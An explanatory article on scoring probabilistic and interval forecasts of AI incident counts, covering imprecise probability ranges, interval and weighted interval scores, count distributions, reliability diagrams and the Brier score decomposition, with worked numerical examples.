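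Failure-First's inconsistent labels can overlap too. In the revised set, "medium" means 50–65% for the insurance forecast and "medium-high" means 60–75%, so a forecaster who put the probability at 62% could choose either. A scorer should use the printed numbers rather than the labels.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. The IPCC and the intelligence agencies use it to describe the quality of the evidence, separately from likelihood, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. A reader used to those reports could take "medium-high confidence" in an injury forecast as a description of the evidence, when Failure-First means the chance of an injury.

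Readers also interpret probability words in their own ways, even when an official scale defines them. In experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people placed "very likely" well below the official 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words brought their interpretations closer to it. So a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by her own scale while her readers infer the wrong probability. The remedy is to print the number every time, since many readers won't look up a table at the back.

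If the author gave neither a number nor a scale, a scorer can ask people to infer a probability from the text. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) took up this problem in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* because research on forecasting had been largely limited to clearly worded forecasts with numerical probabilities. The people inferring the probability should not know the outcome. The score partly reflects how they read the forecast, so it is better evidence of how useful the text is than of what the author believed.

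### Doubt about one's own number

Now suppose that Dana has no fixed scale and is unsure of her number, but thinks every value from 60% to 75% is equally plausible. For a bet on one incident, she should use the average, 67.5%. A colleague who is certain that the probability is 67.5% would make the same bet and get the same score, so Dana's doubt doesn't affect her score on a single incident.

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), a paper on a medical expert system, takes this approach, converting imprecise probabilities into single numbers before calculating the Brier score. It also cites Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen, who showed that a system working through one patient's case should ignore the imprecision and use the mean.

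Dana's doubt can show up across several events if they share the same unknown rate. Say she gives 60–75% to ten incidents and thinks that whatever the right number is, it applies to all ten. If it is really 60%, she should expect six hits, and if it is 75%, seven or eight. This adds to the ordinary variation caused by luck. For *n* events with an average probability *m*, the variance of the number of hits is

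*n* × *m*(1 − *m*) + *n*(*n* − 1) × *v*

where *v* is the variance of her doubt. For a uniform spread, *v* is the squared width divided by 12, or 0.001875 here. The first term is 10 × 0.675 × 0.325 = 2.19 and the second is 90 × 0.001875 = 0.17, so her doubt raises the variance by about 8%. The standard deviation goes from 1.48 hits to 1.54. It would take more than a thousand lists of ten forecasts to distinguish so small a difference from chance. If Dana's doubts about the ten incidents are independent of one another, even this difference disappears.

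The width is clearer as a measure of how quickly she should change her mind. Suppose all ten incidents happen and she then forecasts an eleventh of the same kind. If she began with an even spread over 60–75%, Bayes' rule raises her forecast from 67.5% to only about 70%. If she began with an even spread over 50–85%, it raises her forecast to 78%. Both ranges give the same forecast in January, so a scorer can tell them apart only by looking at the forecasts she makes a year later.

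### Testing the whole band

A more direct check is whether between 60% and 75% of the events given that forecast happened. Because luck can push the observed share outside the range, the test should reject the range only if the number of events that happened would be surprising at every rate within it.

With ten independent forecasts, only 0, 1 or 2 hits would count against the 60–75% band at the 5% level. At a rate of 60%, there is a 1.2% chance of two hits or fewer and a 5.5% chance of three or fewer. At a rate of 75%, there is a 5.6% chance of ten hits, so even ten out of ten is compatible with the band.

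This test can't detect underconfidence, since a forecaster whose "60–75%" events always happen will pass. It is also poor at detecting overconfidence. If the events happen 40% of the time, the forecaster will fail only about one time in six. A single stated probability of 67.5% is slightly easier to contradict, because both 3 hits and 10 hits would count against it.

A longer record helps, but the test stays lenient. With a hundred forecasts in the band, anything from 50 to 83 hits would pass. Failure-First has only three predictions at 60–75%, too few for any outcome to contradict the band at the 5% level. Even zero hits would have a 6.4% chance if the true rate were 60%.

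A forecaster can also make the test easier to pass by widening the ranges. Anyone who reports that a set of ranges "passed" should therefore give their widths and the number of forecasts, and should also test the single probability used to score each forecast.

### When the forecaster refuses to choose a number

The hardest case is a forecaster who doesn't have an average in mind. She may have two sets of evidence, one pointing to 60% and the other to 75%, and see no justified way to weight them. Asking her for 67.5% would force her to claim a belief she doesn't have. Ideally, a score would encourage her to state 60–75% and someone who believes exactly 70% to state 70%.

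In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no such score exists under a set of conditions that look reasonable:

- The score is a single ordinary number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome.
- A tiny change in the range never makes the score jump.
- Forecasters expect a strictly better score from their honest forecast than from any other, whether they hold a range or an exact number.
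- No honest forecast does worse than some other forecast whatever happens.

Any convention for scoring "60–75% likely", including these three, sets two scores, one for if the incident happens and one for if it doesn't. A forecaster can compare these with the Brier scores for exact probabilities.

Under the strict convention, the range scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49, which is better in both cases, so nobody has a reason to state the range. Under the midpoint convention, the range scores the same as 67.5%, so forecasters gain nothing by choosing one over the other. Under the generous convention, the range scores 0.0625 or 0.36. Someone who believes exactly 70% then expects a better score from falsely reporting the range (0.152) than from reporting 70% (0.21).

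With every other pair of numbers, either some exact probability scores better or the same, or people who hold an exact probability have an incentive to state a range instead. A different formula won't fix this as long as exact forecasts get the Brier score.

The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and also that a set of probabilities is a better model of belief than a single one. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two positions are incompatible. For someone scoring incident forecasts, the theorem shows only that a score of this kind can't reward people for reporting imprecise beliefs, not that such beliefs are irrational.

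*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reaches an even starker result by requiring an honest range to do at least as well as any alternative at every probability within it. If someone has no idea and honestly says "0–100%", that forecast must do at least as well as any other whether the event is certain or impossible, so no other forecast can ever beat it. But someone who believes 70% must also do at least as well by saying "70%" as by saying "0–100%". Both conditions hold only if the two forecasts get the same score. The paper concludes that a proper score of this kind must be the same for every forecast, which makes it worthless.

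### Ways around the theorem

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a range can be evaluated only in relation to a decision and a model of how the events arise. They assume a cautious reader who works out the expected loss of each possible action under the worst probability in the range for that action, then picks the action with the smallest such loss. The forecast's score is the loss the reader then suffers.

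Suppose an incident would cost a company $100,000 and a precaution that prevents the loss costs $70,000. A cautious reader who is given the forecast "60–75%" plans for 75%, expects to lose $75,000 without the precaution, and buys it. If the forecast were "67.5%", the same reader would expect to lose $67,500 and wouldn't buy it. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that if the events' true chances vary within the range, no other forecast gives such a reader a better worst-case result than the range itself.

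The score is still not strictly proper, because a single number can sometimes score as well as the range. In this example, "75%" would lead to the same purchase. The range becomes useful when readers face different decisions. A law firm that has hired staff to handle incident claims loses money if no incident happens, so its cautious forecast is 60%. Fröhlich and Williamson show that for any rival forecast, there is some decision for which the true range scores strictly better. This is a good reason to print a range in a report with many kinds of reader.

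They also find that the forecast with the best score may not be calibrated. They call a forecaster calibrated if he or she could insure readers against their losses at the price implied by the forecast and break even in the long run under the worst-case model. A scorer therefore has to check scores and calibration separately for ranges, although the two go together for exact probabilities.

In Singh and colleagues' method, the reader tells the forecaster before the forecast how the range will lead to a decision, for example by averaging it or by planning for the worst case. The forecaster can often get the same score with a different range that leads to the same decision, so the reader also announces a lottery over ways of weighting the two ends and draws one only after receiving the forecast. If the draw falls a third of the way up the range, the reader treats 60–75% as 65%. Because the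 draw could fall anywhere, both ends matter, and Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting score is strictly proper.

The proof assumes that the forecaster adopts the same weighting when she calculates her expected score. If the draw gives 65%, she must also treat the event as 65% likely. A forecaster who always averages her range to 67.5% would expect a slightly better Brier score from stating 67.5% alone. The method therefore works for people who are truly undecided and willing to let the reader decide for them, and it's hard to know whether a given forecaster is one of them.

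Another approach keeps the Brier score but lets the forecaster name every number she would accept as her forecast. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that her answer depends on how she makes decisions. If she accepts any number that is best for at least one probability in her range, she will name everything from 60% to 75%, and the scorer learns the whole range. If she plans for the worst case, she will name only 60%, because it is the point in her range closest to 50%, the forecast that gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. With a range of 45–60%, she would say 50%. The paper also constructs a proper score under which the forecast that scores the same whatever happens is about 58%, and with that score she would say 58% for the 45–60% range. The scorer can't recover her range from a single cautious number.

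None of this gives people who write annual incident lists a formula to apply in December. They rarely know what decisions their readers face, and few readers will announce a lottery. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), which studies how cautious a classifier's predictions should be, describes the closest work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical and lacking a fully operational protocol.

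### What to publish

The practical rule is to publish one number for scoring and say what the range adds. For the injury forecast, the author could write:

> The probability for scoring is 68%. It would be 75% if a company started selling humanoid robots to households by 30 June 2027, and 60% if none did.

This version contains more information than "60–75%", and a scorer can check all of it. The 68% gets an ordinary Brier score, and so does the conditional forecast whose condition was met. The other conditional forecast is void. Readers can also work out that the forecaster thinks household sales are about 53% likely, because a weight of 53% on the 75% forecast and 47% on the 60% forecast gives 68%.

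If the range reflects disagreement within a team, the team should publish each member's number and score the average rather than the midpoint, which can be misleading. If nine people say 60% and one says 75%, the average is 61.5%, but the midpoint is 67.5%. If the range reflects one person's doubt, she can say what evidence would resolve it and forecast her own revision. For example, she might give an 80% chance that her number will be between 60% and 75% after a regulator publishes its injury statistics in March. A scorer can treat that forecast as a prediction interval.

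A forecaster who won't commit to a single number may object that the rule forces her to invent one. She can label it as a number for scoring only and keep the range for cautious readers. If the range is narrow, using a single number also does little harm to her score. If the true chance is anywhere from 60% to 75%, stating 67.5% worsens her expected Brier score by at most 0.0056 compared with knowing the exact chance. With a range of 20–80%, stating 50% could worsen it by 0.09, and readers should pay more attention to the range than to the number.

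When forecasts have already been published as ranges, the scorer should announce before the outcomes are known that the headline score will use the midpoint, and should report the scores for both ends beside it. If two of Failure-First's three forecasts at 60–75% come true, the mean Brier score will be 0.222 at the midpoint, 0.227 at the low end and 0.229 at the high end, so the choice will hardly matter. If none comes true, the score will be 0.456 at the midpoint, 0.360 at the low end and 0.563 at the high end, and a reader who saw only one of these could misjudge how badly the forecasts had done.

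## Scoring a range for a number, such as the year's incident count

The simplest way to judge a set of prediction intervals is to calculate their coverage, the share that contained the true value. Coverage doesn't account for how wide the intervals are, which is why the earlier trick of giving nine vast intervals and one tiny one works. It also doesn't account for the size of a miss. An interval of 250–350 counts as one failure whether the true value is 351 or 3,500.

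Reporting the average width beside the coverage helps, but it doesn't always identify the better forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which some values are much harder to predict than others, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval. All three covered almost exactly 95% of the values. The narrowest kind, with a mean width of 3.79, shrank to a single point when the next value was most uncertain. Another kind, which widened and narrowed with the real uncertainty, had a mean width of 4.00 but did better on a score that counts both width and misses, because its misses were penalized less.

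### The interval score

That score is the interval score. For an interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from *y* to the nearer end, if *y* is outside)

where *α* is the stated chance of a miss. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each incident by which the count falls outside costs 20 points. Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, puts the 90% version in words, as the size of the interval plus 20 times the distance. The trick with the vast intervals now fails, because each interval from zero to a million scores a million.

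The score is proper because a forecaster expects her best score from an interval that leaves 5% of her probability above it and 5% below. If she raises the top of her interval from 350 to 351, the extra width adds 1 point to her penalty whatever the count is, but the change also removes 20 points if the count is above 350. She should therefore raise the top as long as she thinks the chance of a count above it is more than 5%, and stop when that chance reaches 5%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom.

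The penalty per incident rises with the stated confidence, from 4 points for a 50% interval to 10 for an 80% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. If the count is 362, an interval of 250–350 scores 340 as a 90% interval but only 148 as a 50% interval. Forecasters who choose their own level can therefore improve their scores by claiming less confidence for narrower intervals, so everyone being compared should use the same level.

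### Sixteen incidents and a different winner

Here are three possible 90% intervals for the number of incidents in 2025, scored against TechRound's count of 346 and the AI Index's count of 362. The third is a crude baseline that runs from 233, the 2024 count, to 466, twice that count.

| 90% interval | Score if the count is 346 | Score if the count is 362 |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 | 100 | 340 |
| 200–500 | 300 | 300 |
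| 233–466 (baseline) | 233 | 233 |

With a count of 346, the narrow interval has the best score by a wide margin. With 362, it has the worst, because a penalty of 20 × 12 = 240 is added to its 100 points of width. It would have tied with 200–500 at a count of 360, so the ranking of those two forecasters depends on two or three database entries. Each further incident that editors add for 2025 will add 20 points to the narrow interval's penalty, while the score for 200–500 will stay the same until the count passes 500.

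Late additions to the database usually push the incident count up, so a scorer who hasn't fixed the date for reading it in advance can choose which forecast wins by choosing when to read it. Even with a fixed date, it is worth recalculating the scores with a count a few per cent higher.

The baseline scores better than both forecasters on the AI Index's count. The comparison is unfair because nobody published that baseline in January 2025, but it shows how easy it can be to outscore a forecaster.

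### Equal tails

Many intervals can contain 90% of a forecaster's probability. She could leave 5% at each end, or 1% below and 9% above. The interval score rewards equal tails, so it can penalise a forecaster who has followed the instruction "give a range you are 90% sure of".

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no score lets honest forecasters do best by reporting whichever interval they choose, provided it has the right probability, and none makes them do best by reporting the shortest such interval. The organiser therefore has to ask for the equal-tailed interval explicitly, for example by asking for one number that the count has a 5% chance of falling below and another that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

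For incident counts, the equal-tailed interval and the shortest interval with the same probability usually differ little. Suppose a forecaster's median is 330 and she thinks the count could be 39% higher as easily as 28% lower. Her equal-tailed 90% interval might be 237–459. The shortest 90% interval would be about 227–443, with a 7% chance that the count is above it and a 3% chance that it is below. But if she habitually gives the shortest interval, too many counts will land above it, and those misses matter most to a reader preparing for a bad year.

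### Measuring in percentages

The interval score penalizes a miss of 12 incidents equally whether the count is 50 or 5,000. If the count grows by more than half each year, a forecaster who is always about 20% out will miss by more than twice as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, and the latest year will dominate her average score.

Garrabrant recommends taking logarithms of the interval's ends and the true value before calculating the score. The width becomes ln(*u*/*l*), and the distance for a count above the interval becomes ln(*y*/*u*). Logarithms keep numbers in the same order, so the ends still mark the 5% and 95% points and the score is still proper.

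| 90% interval | Log-scale score at 346 | Log-scale score at 362 |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 200–500 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The ranking on the log scale still reverses at a count of about 360, so a change of data vintage can still change which forecast wins. In other cases, taking logarithms does change the ranking. If the count is 362, the interval 260–370 beats 350–465 on the ordinary score because it is 110 wide rather than 115. On the log scale, 350–465 wins because its top is only a third above its bottom, which makes it the narrower interval, at 0.28 against 0.35.

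The log scale suits scores averaged over several years of growth, or over databases of very different sizes. On the ordinary scale, a forecast of the OECD's monthly count, which runs into the hundreds, would far outweigh a forecast of a category with ten incidents a year. The log scale doesn't suit rare categories, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the difference between one incident and two counts as much as the difference between 100 and 200. Adding 1 to every count before taking logarithms avoids the first problem and reduces the second. The ordinary scale is better when each additional incident matters equally, as it does to an agency that has to investigate them all.

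### Several points instead of two

A single interval doesn't show where inside it the count is likely to be. A forecaster can give more detail by stating several quantiles. A quantile is a number that the count has a stated chance of not exceeding. The median is the 50% quantile, and the ends of an equal-tailed 90% interval are the 5% and 95% quantiles.

The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile *r* at level *τ*, it is

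*τ* × (*y* − *r*) if the true value is above *r*, and (1 − *τ*) × (*r* − *y*) if it is below.

For a 95% quantile, each incident by which the forecast is too low adds 0.95 to the pinball loss, and each incident by which it is too high adds only 0.05, so the forecaster has a strong reason to aim high. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends of the range, multiplied by 2/*α*. If the range is 250–350 and the count is 362, the loss is 0.05 × 112 = 5.6 for the bottom and 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 for the top, which gives an interval score of 340, as before. A reader who cares only about unexpectedly high counts can score the 95% quantile alone.

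Some forecasts of AI-related harm already have this form. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median forecast for 2031 is $70 billion, and the experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, which makes $93 billion the 75% quantile. If the FBI then reports $80 billion, the median's loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the 75% quantile's loss is 0.25 × 13 = 3.25, in billions of dollars. The panel also gave figures for 2026, $25 billion if progress by 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, but the FBI's 2026 figure will be known long before anyone can say which condition held.

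Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine a median and several intervals into a weighted interval score. They wrote for a project that collected forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions, where each team submitted a median and 11 intervals. With a median *m* and *K* intervals, the score is

[½ × |*y* − *m*| + the sum of (*α*/2) × interval score] ÷ (*K* + ½)

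The weights reduce the influence of the high-confidence intervals, whose penalties are the steepest.

Scoring a forecast of an incident count takes three lines of arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster's median for 2025 is 310, her 50% interval is 270–355, her 90% interval is 200–500, and the actual count is 362.

- The median is 52 too low, which contributes ½ × 52 = 26.
- The 50% interval scores 85 + 4 × 7 = 113, which contributes 0.25 × 113 = 28.25.
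- The 90% interval scores 300, which contributes 0.05 × 300 = 15.

The total is 69.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 27.7. The score is measured in incidents, so it can be compared directly with an ordinary error. Someone who had published only "310" would score 52. Of the 27.7 points, 14.5 come from the width of the intervals and 13.2 from forecasting too low, and the forecaster can use this breakdown to see what to change.

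### A probability for every count

A forecaster with a statistical model can give a probability for every possible count. The continuous ranked probability score is the sum, over every threshold (at most 300 incidents, at most 301, and so on), of the Brier score for the probability that the count won't exceed it. If the forecaster gave only one number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual count. Bracher and colleagues show that the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score when there are many evenly spaced intervals.

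A cruder version works with ranges of counts. On the healthcare question described earlier, the Good Judgment Open crowd gave 72.5% to 105–134 incidents, 18.5% to 135–164 and 2% to anything higher. The Brier scores for the four boundaries between ranges would add up to 0.64 if the count fell in 135–164, rising to 1.60 if it was 165 or more, because that is further from the range the crowd thought most likely.

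The log score uses only the probability given to what happened. In the same two cases, it would be 1.69 and 3.91. If the count were below 75, which the crowd gave a 0% chance, the log score would be infinite, while the Brier scores would total 1.91.

This difference can reverse a ranking. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. Lower is better on both scores. The first forecast has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its longer tail gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because it was closer to 190. Both forecasts were far too low, but people who had to plan for 190 cases would have been better off with the second.

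Bracher and colleagues point out that the log score becomes improper if it also gives credit for probability placed near the true count, say within ten incidents of it. An American influenza forecasting challenge used a rule of this kind until its 2018–19 edition.

| Score | What the forecaster has to publish |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Many intervals with the same stated confidence |
| Interval score | One equal-tailed interval and its stated confidence |
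| Pinball loss | At least one quantile |
| Weighted interval score | A median and one or more equal-tailed intervals |
| Continuous ranked probability score | A whole distribution, or enough quantiles to approximate one |
| Log score | A probability for every possible count, none of them zero |

A median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval are a good compromise for an annual report. Together they are five numbers, which an author can choose by judgement and a reader can score by hand. The log score is useful mainly for comparing statistical models, because they already produce whole distributions.

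### A published forecast of the annual count

The modellers who forecast 1,250–2,500 incidents for 2030 started from a Poisson model, which assumes that incidents happen independently at some average rate. They let the rate grow faster from 2021 and gave recent years more weight. They then ran many simulations with different growth rates, which gave a wider spread than a plain Poisson model would. Their median forecasts for the AI Incident Database's total were 302 for 2025 and 438 for 2026.

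The modellers already had part of the year's data when they produced the 2025 figure, so no one could have published this kind of forecast in January. Their method scales up a partial count according to how much of a year's total had usually arrived by the same month. They acknowledge that this gives too low a figure if editors are still adding incidents from the months already counted.

In a test using only data from earlier years, the model forecast 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The counts in the dataset were 98, 149 and 215. The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's whole advantage comes from 2024, when the baseline forecast only 160.

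The modellers also used these three years to set the width of their 90% intervals. When they set the uncertainty in growth to about 0.60, the 2023 count fell outside its interval. They settled on 0.686, which put all three counts inside, and described the intervals as well calibrated. But three intervals can only have coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and anyone can reach 100% by widening them enough. The first real test of the width is therefore 2025. Gneiting and Raftery suggest using the interval score to construct intervals as well as to judge them. That score would have penalised the extra width, although three years would still have been very little data.

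The paper gives the ends of the 2030 interval as numbers but shows the 2025 interval only on a chart, so a scorer has to estimate it. The 2030 interval runs from 66% to 131% of its median. The same proportions applied to the 2025 forecast of 302 give an interval of about 198–397, which contains the actual count of 362 and so scores its width, 199. The paper also gives an average relative width of 1.682 for the three test years. If that means 1.682 times the forecast, the 2025 interval would be about 508 wide and score 508.

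The narrower estimate is more plausible. With a setting only an eighth smaller, the 2023 count fell outside its interval, although it was just 24% above the forecast. This could hardly happen if the intervals were close to one and a half times as wide as the forecasts. The 2025 count was 20% above its median, so it probably fell just inside its interval. A score of about 200 would beat all three intervals in the earlier table, partly because the forecast used those months of data.

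The median was still 60 too low, and the modellers' low count for 2024 may explain much of this. Repeating the growth rate from 2023 to 2024 gives a 2025 forecast of 310 from their figure of 215, and 364 from the AI Index's 233. The 18 incidents missing from their 2024 count therefore lower this forecast by 54.

### Why a plain Poisson interval is too narrow

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. With a mean of 302, the standard deviation is √302, or about 17, and the 90% interval is 274–331. A count of 362 is 31 above the top of the interval, so the interval scores 57 + 20 × 31 = 677. Under this distribution, the chance of a count of 362 or more is less than one in 2,000.

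The calculation would be right if the forecaster knew the year's average rate and only luck remained. In practice the rate is the main thing she doesn't know. She can allow for this with a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance is

*m* + *m*²/*k*

for a mean of *m*. The first term is the Poisson variance, and the second represents doubt about the rate. Setting *k* to 25 means that the rate could easily be 20% higher or lower than expected. With a mean of 302, the standard deviation rises to 63 and the 90% interval widens to about 206–412.

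| Forecast for 2025 | 90% interval score | Continuous ranked probability score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 302 | 1,200 | 60 | Infinite |
| Poisson, mean 302 | 677 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Negative binomial, mean 302, *k* = 25 | 206 | 38 | 5.6 |

All three forecasts have the same centre and miss by the same 60 incidents, but the one with the most uncertainty does best on every score. The 20% is an illustration chosen with the outcome known, but the modellers' own errors also support a wider range. In the three test years and 2025, their squared errors averaged about five times what a Poisson distribution implies. Part of that excess comes from a persistent bias, since all four forecasts were too low.

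The database's editorial work can also produce what Atherton calls "very pronounced clusters", such as a concentrated collection of reports from Kosovo in the summer of 2026. An editor who spends a month on one country or one kind of scam can change the annual count in a way that has little to do with how much harm AI did.

How much the counts clump depends on what the forecaster counts. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report variances 12 to 14 times the mean for self-driving cars and deepfakes in the same database. But when they counted self-driving incidents by the month they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean. They associate the much greater spread with counting by report date. The 75 incidents had 565 reports, and one notorious crash can lead to many articles in a single month.

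If the total were as clumped as the self-driving incidents counted by date of event, clumping alone would widen the Poisson interval only to about 271–333, and 362 would still be far outside it. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters more than clumping for an annual total. A forecaster can roughly estimate the right width better from the percentage errors of her past forecasts than from any formula that treats the rate as known.

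Intervals for small counts need a different precaution, because they can extend below zero. Abraham and colleagues also forecast 0.8 self-driving incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. They acknowledge that the negative values are an artefact of their method, which assumes that errors are symmetrical around the forecast. Cutting the interval off at zero would improve its score by 0.9 every month, however many incidents occurred. An interval of 0–2 would score better still in any month with two incidents or fewer, but far worse in a month with three, because each incident above the upper limit of a 95% interval adds a 40-point penalty.

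## Testing whether a set of forecasts is calibrated

Dana's mean Brier score of 0.152 combines calibration with discrimination, so it can't show whether her probabilities were right. The quickest check is to compare the sum of her ten probabilities, 5.65, with the number of events that happened, which was five.

To judge whether a gap of 0.65 matters, the scorer needs to know how much the count could vary by chance. If the events are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the list. For Dana that is 1.7275, which gives a standard deviation of 1.31. If her probabilities were exactly right, between three and eight events would happen about 98% of the time. Five or fewer would happen 44% of the time, so her total gives no reason to doubt her probabilities.

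But the total can be right while the individual probabilities are badly off, as the first section explained.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows which stated probabilities were too high or too low. The horizontal axis is the stated probability and the vertical axis is the share of events given that probability that happened, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Dana used seven different probabilities, none of them more than twice, so each of her points can only be at 0%, 50% or 100%. The usual remedy is to group nearby forecasts into bins and plot one point for each bin. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing the point at the bin's average forecast rather than at the bin's centre, which can mislead when the forecasts cluster at one end.

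The choice of bins can change the verdict. Here is the highest bin in three diagrams of Dana's forecasts.

| Bins | Forecasts in the highest bin | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, split at 50% | 7 | 73% | 71% |
| Five equal bins, with boundary forecasts in the bin above | 3 | 83% | 67% |
| Five equal bins, with boundary forecasts in the bin below | 1 | 90% | 100% |

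At the top of the scale, she looks calibrated in the first diagram, overconfident in the second and underconfident in the third. Larger sets of forecasts have the same problem. In a paper before their solar flare comparison, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, over one rainy season. The diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 equal bins, and only the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike near 25%.

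Their solution sets the bins from the data, on the assumption that events with higher forecasts should not happen less often. The scorer sorts the forecasts and records how often events happened at each stated probability. Wherever the frequency falls as the forecast rises, the scorer merges the neighbouring groups and averages their outcomes, repeating this until no falls remain. Dana's frequencies, from her 5% forecast to her 90% forecast, are 0%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 100%, 50% and 100%. The only fall is between her 70% and 80% forecasts. Merging those two groups gives three events out of four, or 75%, which leaves no falls and completes the diagram.

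Two scorers who use this method will always draw the same diagram. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the method came closer to the true frequencies than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size. But it can't add information, so Dana's point at 90% still rests on a single event.

Consistency bands show how much of the distance from the diagonal could be luck. The scorer assumes that every stated probability is right, simulates the outcomes thousands of times, redraws the diagram each time and shades the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. Dimitriadis and colleagues use these bands by default because most readers want to know whether a calibrated forecaster could have produced the same picture by chance. With two bins, the band for Dana's seven higher forecasts runs from three events to all seven, or 43% to 100%. For her three lower forecasts it runs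 from none to two, so nearly any diagram she could have produced would have stayed inside the bands.

With enough forecasts, common faults can be recognised from the shape of the line. An overconfident forecaster's line is flatter than the diagonal, because events given 10% happen more often than that and events given 90% happen less often. An underconfident forecaster's line is steeper. The whole line lies above the diagonal if the forecasts are too low across the board, and below it if they are too high. A list of rare incidents may contain no forecasts above 30%. A line above the diagonal could then mean either that the forecaster underestimates incidents in general or that she is overconfident, and only forecasts above 50% could show which.

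### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and *f*, the share of all the forecast events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*).

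The table applies this to Ada, Ben and Cora, who forecast the same twenty events in the first section, and to Dana's separate list.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| Cora | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Dana | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.152 |

Cora could have matched Ben by saying 50% wherever she said 90%, without learning anything new about AI incidents. Ada can't improve by adjusting her numbers, because she doesn't know which events are more likely than others. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so neither Cora nor Ada could have changed it.

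The Niamey forecasts include a real case like Cora's. The European weather centre's forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for stating the season's overall frequency of rain every day. Their miscalibration was 0.066 and their discrimination 0.044. Correcting the percentages in hindsight would have lowered the score to 0.200, better than the uncorrected score of any of the three rival methods. On days when the centre gave a chance of rain between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time.

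A little miscalibration can be worth accepting. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts come true, but is clearly more useful. In the decomposition, this forecaster loses 0.0005 through miscalibration and gains 0.0019 through discrimination.

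Dana's own split is unreliable because her groups are so small. If she had never used the same number twice, each group would have held one event, with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Her discrimination would then have been 0.25, the highest possible for her list, whatever numbers she had chosen. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, warns of problems when there are almost as many different probabilities as forecasts. He also shows that miscalibration is how much the score improves when the scorer replaces each forecast with a corrected one, so the scorer can choose a better correction. With the merged groups from the bin-free diagram, Dana's miscalibration falls to 0.027 and her discrimination to 0.125. The three parts still combine to give 0.152.

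### Expected calibration error

Research on machine learning often reports a single figure, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each:

sum over bins of (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |average forecast − share that happened|

Dana's figure is 0.065 with two bins, 0.145 or 0.085 with five bins, depending on the version, and 0.205 with a separate bin for each stated probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that the figure doesn't show the direction of the errors, so it can mix overconfidence with underconfidence.

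Expected calibration error is also biased upwards in small sets. A gap can't be less than zero, so gaps caused by chance in different bins add up instead of cancelling out. In a bin with a single 70% forecast, the gap has to be either 30 or 70 percentage points, even if 70% was exactly right. If all Dana's probabilities were exactly right, her expected calibration error with a separate bin for each probability would average 0.27. Her actual error of 0.205 is lower than a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect.

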